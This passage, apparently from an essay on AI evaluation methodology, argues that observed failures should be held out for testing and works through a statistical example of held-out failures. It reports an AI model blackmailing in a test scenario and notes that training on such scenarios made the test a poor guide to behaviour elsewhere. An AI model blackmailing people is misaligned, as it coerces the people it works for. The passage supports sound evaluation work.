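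A developer who can train a model without using observed failures should save those failures for testing. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so the test had become a poor guide to how it would behave in them.

Suppose a developer has twenty confirmed failures that the old model repeats reliably. At the earlier illustrative price of $3,751 each, they cost about $75,000. If the developer trains a new model only on principles and it handles all twenty correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that the correction covers at least 86% of failures like these. The result would be much weaker evidence if the developer had trained on the same twenty. The developer can reuse them on later models, but the score will gradually become less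 informative about other failures if the developer keeps choosing the training data that scores best on these twenty.
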